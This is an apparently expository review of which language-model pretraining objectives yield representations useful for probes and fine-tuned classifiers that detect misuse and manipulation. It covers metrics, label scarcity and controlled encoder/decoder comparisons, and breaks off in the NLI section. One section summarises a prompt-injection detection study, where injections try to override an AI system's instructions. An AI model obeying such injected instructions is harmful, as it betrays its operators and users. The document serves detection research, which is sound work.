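# Which pretraining objectives produce representations that transfer to detecting manipulation and misuse

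## The detection task and what a pretrained backbone contributes

A safety classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, such as a request to a chatbot or a message between two people, as harmful or not. Developers usually start with a language model pretrained on a very large body of text, called the backbone, and add a small classifier that learns to recognize harmful text from labelled examples. The backbone turns each text into a list of numbers, which is the small classifier's only input. With a few hundred labelled examples, detection depends heavily on the distinctions the backbone already makes.

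Backbones differ in their pretraining objective, the task a model is trained on before it is trained on any detection labels. Five objectives are in wide use: predicting words, judging whether one sentence entails another, matching paraphrases, retrieving the passage that answers a query, and following instructions. Most have nothing to do with harm, so the practical question is which ones still produce representations that a small classifier can use to detect misuse and manipulation.

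### Misuse and manipulation

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately directing an AI system towards harm, against the developer's wishes. A detector has only the wording of the request to work from, which may not reveal whether the user intends harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), AI providers can find it hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

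Manipulation is steering someone by pressure, guilt or deceit, whether the manipulator is a person or an AI model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the other person can examine. Manipulation bypasses that examination, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception as a kind of manipulation but coercion as separate, because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) adds a motive, defining manipulation as using language to change or control another person's mental state for the manipulator's own benefit.

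A text detector can at best recognise manipulative conduct, not determine whether it worked. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Why labels are few

Good labels take a lot of human time. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, 12 annotators produced 86,736 annotations, at least three for each item. Wang and colleagues needed more than 13,000 annotations from 17 students to get 4,000 usable movie dialogues. Candidates were also hard to find because manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation. GPT-4 flagged 1,378 dialogues as manipulative, but the team judged only 464 of them to be so.

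Annotators also disagree about the correct labels. The *Aegis2.0* annotators agreed about 74% of the time. On the movie dialogues, agreement reached a kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for harmful prompts, and its new human labels matched the original dataset's labels for only 72% of prompts. The study deliberately used difficult prompts, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher. Even so, in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators reviewed the same 1,050 exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

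Language models used as annotators also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of them and found conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples. This disagreement limits what a comparison of backbones can show. If careful annotators disagree on a tenth of the test set, a two-point gap between detectors may reflect whose labels the testers used.

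Some examples are too sensitive to share. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency had to keep part of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. In spam experiments in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), modest use of synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but performance fell when synthetic examples outnumbered real ones ten or twenty to one.

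### From a text to a flag

The backbone first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and revises these vectors through a series of layers. Nearly all current backbones are transformers, networks that use the vectors of other tokens to revise each token's vector. An encoder uses the whole text for this, while a decoder, the design behind most chatbots, uses only the token itself and the text before it.

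A text of *n* tokens now has *n* vectors, x₁ to xₙ, and the classifier needs one. Pooling is the rule that turns the many into a single embedding, **e**. The commonest rule is the average, and the rest is a weighted sum:

e = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

s = w · e + b

The classifier learns the weights *w* and the offset *b*. The score *s* is higher when the classifier rates the text as more likely to be harmful, and the detector flags the text when *s* exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this design as a baseline for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its vectors come from a middle layer of Google's Gemini model.

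For example, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the vectors of a prompt's last eight tokens to get an embedding of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to at most 450 labelled prompts. A score of zero means an estimated probability of one half that the prompt is unsafe, so zero is the default threshold.

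The pooling rule can determine which information reaches the classifier. Averaging dilutes one harmful sentence in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues also tried rules that keep the highest-scoring tokens. In a decoder, only the last token's vector can draw on the entire prompt, so *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses that vector alone as the embedding. If a comparison of two backbones also changes the pooling rule, it cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

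### Probes and fine-tuning

A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors from a frozen backbone, whose weights do not change. A linear probe on an embedding of 4,096 numbers learns 4,097 parameters. Fine-tuning continues to train the backbone's weights, which number from tens of millions to many billions, on the labelled examples.

If the embedding does not separate two kinds of text, a probe trained on it cannot separate them either. Fine-tuning can create a distinction that pretraining left out, although with few labels it may instead fit accidents of the sample. Probe results are therefore more direct evidence about a pretraining objective, because a fine-tuned detector's results also reflect what fine-tuning changed.

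Probes also take little computation, especially when the backbone is the chatbot itself, because the chatbot already computes the vectors to answer and only the probe has to be added. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to judge each request.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector goes through 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful.

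| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 45/900 or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, 20/100 or 20%. Recall is the share it catches, 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80/125 or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

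F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

F1 depends on how common harmful texts are. With a hundred times as many harmless texts and the same two error rates, the detector would raise 4,500 false alarms alongside its 80 correct flags, and F1 would fall to about 0.03. An F1 score from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on a service where harm is rare.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing backbones, but it doesn't measure how a detector performs at the threshold it actually uses. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents ordinary model updates that changed AUC little but shifted the false positive rate at the old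 threshold. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test suite, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its false-positive limit for whole sessions, because one false flag can interrupt legitimate work. Kramár and colleagues also gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. Tests can understate how often these errors occur in use. Anthropic measured a detection rate of 94.8% and no false positives when it tested the nuclear classifier on synthetic prompts, but in use the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

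### How an objective shapes what a classifier can use

A vector computed from a text cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. What pretraining can do is make the information easier to extract. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, explain this with encryption. An encrypted review still contains its author's opinion, in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could recover it, but an ordinary classifier can do nothing with it. They measure what a limited family of classifiers, V, can use:

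usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any classifier in V can achieve when predicting the label Y without the input. H_V(Y | X) is the same quantity when the classifier has the input X. If half the texts are harmful, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe on a backbone's embeddings reduces the average surprise to 0.4 bits, those embeddings contain 0.6 bits of information about the label that a linear probe can use. Another backbone's embeddings of the same texts might contain only 0.1 usable bits.

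For two texts with embeddings e₁ and e₂, the probe's scores differ by w · (e₁ − e₂), which is at most the length of *w* times the distance between the embeddings. Training on few examples usually includes a penalty that keeps *w* short. So if pretraining rewarded the backbone for placing two texts close together, the probe must give them nearly the same score, whatever their labels. A large distance doesn't guarantee different scores, because only the part of the difference that lies along *w* affects them. A pretraining objective therefore helps when it preserves the differences that matter for harm and places them along directions that the probe can learn from a few labels.

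Experiments with older networks support this. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, trained one type of recurrent network on several objectives and then asked a small classifier which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The classifier was right 87.3% of the time when the network had been trained on entailment, 58.3% when it had been trained on English–French translation, and 17.5% when it had been trained to reproduce the input sentence. A network that reproduces a sentence must have kept its words, but Conneau and colleagues suggest that it kept them in a form too complex for the classifier, much as in the encryption example. Translation did better than entailment at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped (73.7% to 65.1%), so neither objective was better on both tests.

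These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not a sound basis for choosing a backbone today. The networks differed in training text as well as objective, each small classifier was trained on 100,000 examples, and transformers have since replaced recurrent networks. Pooling also had as large an effect as the objective. An entailment-trained network scored 47.3% on the word test when it used its last state instead of the maximum over all states.

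Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that training current embedding models on paraphrase, entailment and retrieval data rewards surface meaning and leaves intent and stance weakly represented. Across seven datasets on implied meaning, including implicit hate speech and political bias, a baseline built on token counts averaged 62.2% accuracy. Encoder models reached 64.8% to 69.8%, and embeddings built from large language models reached 73.5% to 75.2%. The encoder results fit the argument, but the two groups of models differ in size and training data as well as in objective, so the comparison cannot establish what caused the difference in accuracy.

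### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, an experimenter would train backbones of the same architecture and size on the same texts, with the same amount of computation, and vary only the objective. Every backbone would then get the same labelled examples, pooling rule, kind of classifier and tuning effort. The experimenter would use several random seeds because small samples give unstable results. No known study does this for all five objectives on one small set of safety labels.

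*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) shows how much one uncontrolled variable can affect a comparison between encoders. ModernBERT's developers had reported better results than the older DeBERTaV3, but had not disclosed their training data. Antoun and colleagues trained a French ModernBERT on the same data as a French DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned both, and averaged the results over five seeds. DeBERTaV3 scored higher on every task, for instance 84.8% to 83.3% on entailment. The experiment still does not isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because the models differ in architecture as well as in objective (ModernBERT predicts hidden words, while DeBERTaV3 detects replaced ones).

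A fair comparison also needs a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses only counts of words or characters. Without one, a high score may only mean that harmful and harmless examples contain different words. Wang and colleagues tested probes for malicious prompts and found accuracy above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but word-count classifiers came close to that. The comparison should also include an out-of-distribution test, on data from sources or of kinds absent from training. The accuracy of some of those same probes fell almost to zero on malicious prompts from unseen datasets.

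### Three pairs of sentences

Three pairs of short texts help show how the objectives differ. Pair A comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 250 safe prompts that look alarming and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits. Pairs B and C are made up.

| Pair | First text | Second text | Shared | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "How can I kill a Python process?" | "How can I kill a person?" | Words | Harm |
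| B | "I'd like you to stay, but it's your choice" | "If you loved me, you would stay" | Topic | Conduct |
| C | "If you loved me, you would stay" | "After all I've paid for, you owe me this" | Conduct | Words |

A good detector scores the two texts of pair A far apart, because stopping a computer program harms nobody. It does the same for pair B, where one speaker leaves the decision open and the other presents staying as proof of love. In pair C both speakers use guilt, so both texts should score high, although they share only the words "you" and "me". Almost nothing a word-count classifier learns from the line about love applies to the line about money. A pretrained backbone might close this kind of gap.

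Embeddings organized by topic would also group the wrong two sentences across pairs B and C, because "If you loved me, you would stay" is closer in topic to the harmless request to stay than to the complaint about money. The labels are open to argument, since either guilt line could be a clumsy but honest plea in the right conversation. The later sections' conclusions about how an objective treats these pairs are inferred from what that objective rewards, not measured.

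## Predicting masked or next words

Most text backbones are first trained to predict words, because the answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it. Masked language modelling (MLM), used to train encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, hides some words of a text and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Causal language modelling (CLM) trains the model to predict each word from the words before it, and is the first stage of training for nearly every chatbot. Replaced-token detection, a variant for encoders, trains the model to spot words that another model has swapped in.

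### The three losses

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, give the first two losses in a common notation. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, with M as the set of hidden positions:

L_MLM = − Σ (i in M) log p(xᵢ | the text with the positions in M hidden)

L_CLM = − Σ (t = 1 to T) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model gives the right token a high probability. Hiding the last word of the harmless half of pair A leaves "How can I kill a Python ____?" If the model gives "process" a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. At a probability of 0.05, it is about 3. To predict "process" well, the model needs a vector at the blank that reflects that "kill" and "Python" are computing terms here, which is also why the request is harmless. MLM can therefore teach a distinction that a misuse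 detector needs, but only as a by-product. Hiding the last word of "How can I kill a person?" leaves "How can I kill a ____?", which "process", "wasp" and "person" all fit. The average loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word fills that blank in the pretraining text, regardless of whether the resulting request is harmful.

A decoder trained with CLM computes each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. Both texts in this pair begin "How can I kill a", so those five words have identical vectors in both. If each word and the question mark is one token, five of the eight vectors in the Python question also occur in the question about killing a person, and averaging all eight dilutes the difference between the texts. In an encoder, even "kill" can have a different vector in each text.

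Replaced-token detection is the objective of ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3. As Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026), in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, describe it, a small auxiliary model replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the backbone predicts for every token whether it is original or replaced. If yₜ is 1 for a replaced token and 0 otherwise, and dₜ is the backbone's estimated probability of a replacement, the loss is

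L_RTD = − Σ (t = 1 to T) [yₜ log dₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − dₜ)]

Suppose the auxiliary model turns the example into "How can I kill a Python script?" The correct label is "replaced" for "script" and "original" for every other token. The sum has a term for every token, while MLM with one hidden word has a single term. Training on these labels also rewards sensitivity to small substitutions, which could help with pair A, but the labels mark only whether a token was replaced. "How can I kill a person?" is ordinary English, and if nobody has altered it, every token is labeled "original".

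### Why the embedding is left untrained

Each term in these losses measures a prediction made from the vector at a single position. No term includes the embedding **e**, the average that a probe receives, so two backbones could reach the same loss and still differ widely in how well their averages separate harmful from harmless texts.

Another problem with MLM is that its loss counts only hidden positions, while a detector's input has no hidden words. The probe therefore averages vectors that the loss never scored directly. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, looked for effects of this mismatch in RoBERTa-base, whose token vectors have 768 numbers. They ran 5 million tokens of text through the model, once with 15% of the tokens hidden and once intact, and counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the vectors.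 The intact text generally required fewer directions, and the difference was larger in the deeper layers.

Meng and colleagues argue that the model reserves some dimensions for mask tokens. Their supporting proof covers only the attention mechanism, not the other parts of a transformer layer. Fine-tuning then has to either leave the reserved dimensions unused or train them from the labelled examples alone, which risks overfitting. Some MLM recipes leave a tenth of the selected words visible, but Meng and colleagues consider that signal too sparse to solve the problem.

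### What a frozen backbone provides

Unused dimensions matter to a detector only if they make classification worse. To test this, Dervishi and colleagues trained three models with the same corpus, tokenizer and 28-layer encoder, for 50 billion tokens each. One used MLM (a modern BERT) and one used replaced-token detection (ELECTRA). The third was their own design, CrossBERT, which moves word prediction out of the encoder. Its encoder processes only the visible words, and a separate six-layer module predicts the hidden ones from the encoder's vectors. Meng and colleagues had proposed a similar split in 2023.

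They then averaged the last layer's vectors and fitted linear probes on up to 10,000 examples per task. The tasks came from GLUE, a set of English language tests that includes sentiment, paraphrase and entailment. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model.

| Backbone | GLUE, fine-tuned | GLUE, linear probe | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, linear probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT (MLM) | 86.4 | 67.4 | 95.1 | 84.9 |
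| ELECTRA (replaced tokens) | 87.8 | 76.9 | 94.6 | 86.9 |
| CrossBERT (MLM with separate predictor) | 86.6 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 90.6 |

Fine-tuning hides most of the gap between the three averages, which spread over 9.5 points when the models are frozen but fall within 1.4 points of one another after fine-tuning. CrossBERT had a lower average than ELECTRA but led it by 3.7 points on sentiment, the task closest in form to misuse detection because it gives one label to one text. BERT's probe scored about 10 points below fine-tuned BERT on sentiment and 28 points below it on entailment (58.6 versus 86.5).

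The problem persisted with more pretraining. ModernBERT, a published MLM encoder trained with about 70 times as much computation as this BERT, reached 90.5 when fine-tuned but only 71.2 with a probe. The published DeBERTaV3 had the highest probe average, 81.3, but it also differs from the three matched models in data, architecture and computation.

Some of BERT's shortfall comes from the choice of layer. Taking vectors from three layers before the end raised its average from 67.4 to 70.2, which fits the view that the last layers specialize in guessing words. Changing the layer takes a detector's developer almost no effort. When Dervishi and colleagues hid 40% of the words instead of 20%, BERT's probe average fell to 61.0. The same change lowered the classification scores of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' fine-tuned 610-million-parameter models by only about half a point.

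ELECTRA's good probe results did not extend to comparing whole texts. Dervishi and colleagues kept each backbone frozen, trained a small pooling module on 500,000 search queries, and tested the resulting embeddings on MTEB, a benchmark that covers classification, clustering, similarity and retrieval. CrossBERT scored 53.6, BERT 42.1 and ELECTRA 22.4, and ELECTRA scored 0.0 on retrieval. They don't explain why ELECTRA did so badly. CrossBERT had an advantage because its pooling module started from the pretrained predictor, but without that start it scored 53.7 on a newer version of the benchmark, well above BERT's 45.9. A backbone trained on replaced tokens therefore looks risky for a detector that flags texts by their similarity to known bad examples, though it looks reasonable for a linear probe.

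Dervishi and colleagues also conclude that MLM's frozen vectors get worse as models grow, since their two largest BERTs scored below the smallest. That conclusion is less secure because their large BERT runs had loss spikes, and a 2-billion-parameter BERT trained with different settings scored 72.2, compared with 63.0 and 64.6 for two 1-billion-parameter versions. Failed optimization could explain part of the decline.

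The study has no comparable causal language model. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes work on a frozen decoder, but Gemini is much larger and has been instruction-tuned, so the results do not isolate the effect of next-word prediction.

### MLM and CLM after fine-tuning

Two controlled comparisons cover the case where developers can fine-tune the model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. The main pretraining runs used 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order for every model. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve datasets with six learning rates and five random seeds, for more than 15,000 runs. For classification, they averaged the token vectors and tested three tasks: sentiment, whether two questions mean the same thing, and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another.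 The MLM models below were trained with 40% of the tokens masked, and the numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Parameters | Objective | Sentiment | Same question | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 210M | MLM | 90.4 | 85.5 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| 210M | CLM | 90.0 | 83.8 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| 610M | MLM | 91.4 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 87.0 |
| 610M | CLM | 91.1 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| 1B | MLM | 92.9 | 87.4 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
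| 1B | CLM | 92.5 | 83.7 | 71.9 | 82.7 |

MLM has the higher average at every size, but nearly all of its lead comes from the two tasks that compare a pair of sentences. On sentiment, the difference is never more than half a point, and the confidence intervals overlap. Detecting manipulation in one prompt at a time is more like the sentiment task, so the averages probably overstate how much MLM would help. However, one sentiment dataset is weak evidence for this, because film reviewers tend to state their opinions more openly than manipulators state their aims.

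The fine-tuning procedure may also have widened the gap. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave every model access to the whole text during fine-tuning. Until then, the CLM models had used only earlier words, so they had at most 1,000 steps to learn to use later ones.

CLM learned faster at first because it trains on a prediction for every token. After 2,000 pretraining steps, or nearly 5 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter CLM model averaged 73.6% on classification, compared with 68.2% for its MLM counterpart, but MLM was ahead by step 10,000. CLM models were also less sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate. This could help when only a few hundred labels are available, because a tiny validation set is a poor guide to the best rate. The experiments did not test that case, since they allowed up to 32,000 training examples per task.

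For a fixed number of training steps, starting with CLM and finishing with MLM worked best. With 42,000 steps, using CLM for roughly the first quarter gave 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for MLM alone and 83.6% for CLM alone. With 22,000 steps, the gain over MLM alone shrank to about a quarter of a point.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Seq vs Seq*. Their Ettin suite pairs an encoder with a decoder at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair have the same architecture and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in their objective and the attention pattern that goes with it. On MNLI, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3, higher than the 1-billion-parameter decoder's 89.9.

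That comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the 1-billion-parameter models were trained on only a third of the data. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3 and its matched decoder 88.2. The encoder won at all six sizes, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. But MNLI was the only classification task on which Weller and colleagues compared the pairs, and it is the task where Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the widest gap. In both studies, the MLM models could attend to the whole text during pretraining, while the CLM models could attend only to earlier words, so neither study separates the effect of the loss from that of the attention pattern.

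### Converting a decoder into an encoder

The largest and most heavily trained language models are decoders, so it would be convenient to turn one into an encoder by briefly training it with MLM. The two studies have conflicting results on whether this works better than starting with an encoder.

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Weller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 610M | 400M |
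| Original pretraining | 100 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Conversion | 52 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Tokens hidden in conversion | 40% | 15% |
| MNLI, converted decoder | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| MNLI, encoder from the start | 83.3 | 91.3 |

The length of the conversion cannot explain the disagreement, since it is almost the same in both cases. The choice of task cannot explain it either, because the results conflict on MNLI itself. Model size is also an unlikely cause, since the converted decoder lost at all six sizes in the Ettin suite. The baselines differ, but in a way that would favor the opposite results. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave their encoder as much extra training as the converted decoder, while Weller and colleagues gave their encoder none, and their encoder still won.

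Weller and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of the amount of original pretraining. They argue that CLM looks good after 100 billion tokens because it learns from every token, and that this advantage disappears at scale. This explanation fits only partly, because the CLM model had already fallen 3.4 points behind on classification by the end of the 100 billion tokens, so the conversion did not start from a lead. The relative length of the conversion may matter more. It was half as long as the original training in one study and a fortieth as long in the other, and a model trained on 2 trillion tokens may be harder to change.

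Another possible explanation is the number of predictions made in training. Hiding 40% of 52 billion tokens gives about 21 billion predictions, and hiding 15% of 50 billion gives 7.5 billion. Weller and colleagues also used a variant of MLM that predicts each hidden token from the vector of the token before it. But a much shorter conversion by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, with only about 2 billion predictions, raised the MNLI score from 75.5 to 78.2, so a shortage of predictions does not explain why the Ettin conversion lowered it slightly, from 88.2 to 87.6.

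Differences in fine-tuning might explain why the two studies' results differ. Weller and colleagues searched 160 combinations of settings per model, with up to four passes over the MNLI training data, whereas Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped at 1,000 steps. Converting a decoder would help most when fine-tuning is too short to teach it to use later words. If that is the cause, conversion should also help when labels are scarce, but neither study tested this. Weller and colleagues released more than 200 checkpoints, so other researchers could test some of these explanations by converting decoders from different points of the same training run.

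The reverse conversion in the Ettin suite, from encoder to decoder, suggests that early training has a lasting effect. At 400 million parameters, the encoder that continued training with CLM scored 89.4 on MNLI, higher than both the ordinary decoder and the decoder converted with MLM.

### A detour through next-word prediction

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found such a mark in encoders that were already fully pretrained. To adapt ModernBERT and its French counterpart to biomedical text, they switched to CLM for 10 to 50 billion tokens, then returned to MLM for a tenth as long. A control model used MLM throughout, with the same data and computation.

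Averaged over eight French tasks, the CLM detour raised F1 from 58.9% to 61.6% for a model of 150 million parameters and from 63.0% to 64.2% for one of 350 million. On eleven English tasks, the gain was only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the difference to the models' earlier training data, which was general web text without biomedical sources for the French model but probably included some biomedical papers for the English one. The gain also depended on changes to the lowest layers. Freezing the first eight of 22 layers during the CLM phase reduced the French average to 59.3%, close to the control, while freezing the middle layers left it at 61.2%.

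Two of their tests used frozen backbones. On a French clinical classification task, a linear probe scored 39.9% with the detour and 32.8% without it. Fine-tuning scored 67.4% and 63.4% respectively, so even the better frozen embedding fell far short of fine-tuning. In the other test, they inserted a made-up medical fact into a document and used a probe on a single summary token to detect it. Accuracy was 62.2% with the detour and 51.6% without. The MLM model's accuracy fell from 57% at 512 tokens to 43% at 8,192.

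A harmful sentence buried in a long document poses a similar problem, so safety teams have some reason to try the method. However, Touchent and de la Clergerie tested only biomedical text, and a detour requires billions of tokens of unlabelled text from the target domain. A team with a few hundred labels would benefit mainly if someone else released the adapted backbone.

### Evidence from prompt injection

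None of these experiments used safety labels, but Akinrele and Gowda (2026) did in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, with a training set of realistic size. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-base on 694 prompts, 504 of them adversarial. The adversarial prompts included direct requests for harmful help and prompt injections, which try to override an AI system's instructions. They repeated the experiment on three random splits and added a text-only baseline built on weighted word counts.

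The table shows the mean results on held-out prompts from the training sources and on an out-of-distribution test, which mixes harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the adversarial and harmless classes.

| Test | Measure | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Word counts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training sources | Macro-F1 | 0.954 | 0.935 | 0.595 |
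| Training sources | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.551 | 0.744 | 0.276 |
| New sources | Macro-F1 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.496 |
| New sources | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.436 | 0.337 | 0.111 |

RoBERTa has the higher macro-F1 on familiar sources and DeBERTa on new ones. When false positives are limited to 1%, DeBERTa has the higher recall on familiar sources and RoBERTa on new ones. Several of these leads are too small or too noisy to rely on. The macro-F1 gap on new sources is 0.005, while the standard deviation across splits is 0.027 for RoBERTa and 0.042 for DeBERTa. The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit allows no false positives, and a single unusual prompt can set the threshold. RoBERTa's recall advantage on new sources is more credible because that test set has 384 harmless prompts.

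Both encoders clearly beat word counts on these two tests. On a third, which pairs injection attacks with harmless prompts that contain suspicious wording, the word-count model had the highest macro-F1 of all the detectors, 0.808. DeBERTa's recall at 5% false positives on that test averaged 0.600 across the three splits, with a standard deviation of 0.369. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks in this dataset contain highly distinctive words.

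The study provides no basis for ranking pretraining objectives, because RoBERTa and DeBERTa also differ in architecture and pretraining data. Akinrele and Gowda identify the second model only as DeBERTa-base. The original DeBERTa was trained with MLM, and only version 3 switched to replaced-token detection, so the two encoders may share an objective. Akinrele and Gowda also tested an existing injection scanner built on DeBERTaV3, which scored 0.724 on a standard injection benchmark and 0.454 on the test with suspicious but harmless prompts. Its developers had trained it on different examples, so its failures could just as well come from the labels as from the backbone.

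## Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) trains a model to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the neutral class). Word prediction never requires a model to decide whether two texts agree. People have to write and label the NLI pairs, so the datasets are tiny compared with the text used for word prediction. Developers normally use them in a second stage of training, on a backbone that already predicts words, so any benefit of NLI adds to what the model learned from word prediction.

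### The task and its loss

An encoder processes the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, so each token's vector can draw on both texts. An output layer, called the head, then computes one score per class: z_e for entailment, z_n for neutral and z_c for contradiction. These become probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, y:

p_e = exp(z_e) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_n) + exp(z_c)), and likewise for p_n and p_c

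L_NLI = − log p_y

MNLI, a test in the previous section, is also the usual training set for NLI, with about 393,000 pairs. One pair has the premise "I want to go back to Marguerite" and the hypothesis "I never want to return to Marguerite". They share a topic and most of their words, but the loss is high if the model predicts entailment. NLI therefore trains a backbone to separate texts that share a topic but make different claims, which is close to what pairs A and B require.

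Researchers use NLI in three ways, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Use | Input at detection | What remains from NLI training |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate training | The message | The backbone's weights |
| Ready classifier | The message and a definition of the harm | The backbone's weights and the head |
| Sentence embeddings | The message, for comparison with stored vectors | A backbone trained to produce comparable embeddings |

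### NLI as an intermediate step

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, trained 24-layer BERT on MNLI, gave it a new head, and fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks. In one set of experiments, they limited each task to 1,000 training examples. Each score below is the best of 20 runs.

| Target task | Input | BERT | BERT after MNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Entailment (RTE) | Two texts | 69.0 | 82.7 |
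| Question and answer (QNLI) | Two texts | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | Two texts | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Sentiment (SST) | One text | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | One text | 54.0 | 44.0 |

The gain of nearly 14 points is on an entailment task, so the model was mostly getting more practice at entailment. Both single-text tasks got worse, and a misuse detector usually receives a single text. The drop on sentiment is small, though, and with all 67,000 training examples the MNLI step raised the sentiment score by 0.7 points, so NLI seems to have little effect on sentiment either way.

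Intermediate training also made fine-tuning more stable. With up to 5,000 examples, five of plain BERT's 20 sentiment runs ended close to random guessing, compared with one after the MNLI step. The table doesn't show this benefit because it reports only the best of 20 runs. A team that can do only a few runs, and has too few labels to tell which are good, would gain more from the extra step than these scores suggest.

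Across all the tasks, GPT, an early decoder, gained more from the intermediate task than BERT did. Its score on paraphrase rose from 70.1 to 79.2. Phang and colleagues suggest that GPT gained more because its classifier uses the last token's vector, which next-word prediction never trained to represent a whole text. The intermediate task provides that training.

### A definition as the classifier

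A developer can also keep the NLI head and treat detection as entailment. The message is the premise, and the hypothesis is a definition of the harm, such as "The speaker uses guilt to get their way". The scores below are made up to show the arithmetic for pair B.

| Premise | z_e | z_n | z_c | p_e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "If you loved me, you would stay" | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.71 |
| "I'd like you to stay, but it's your choice" | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |

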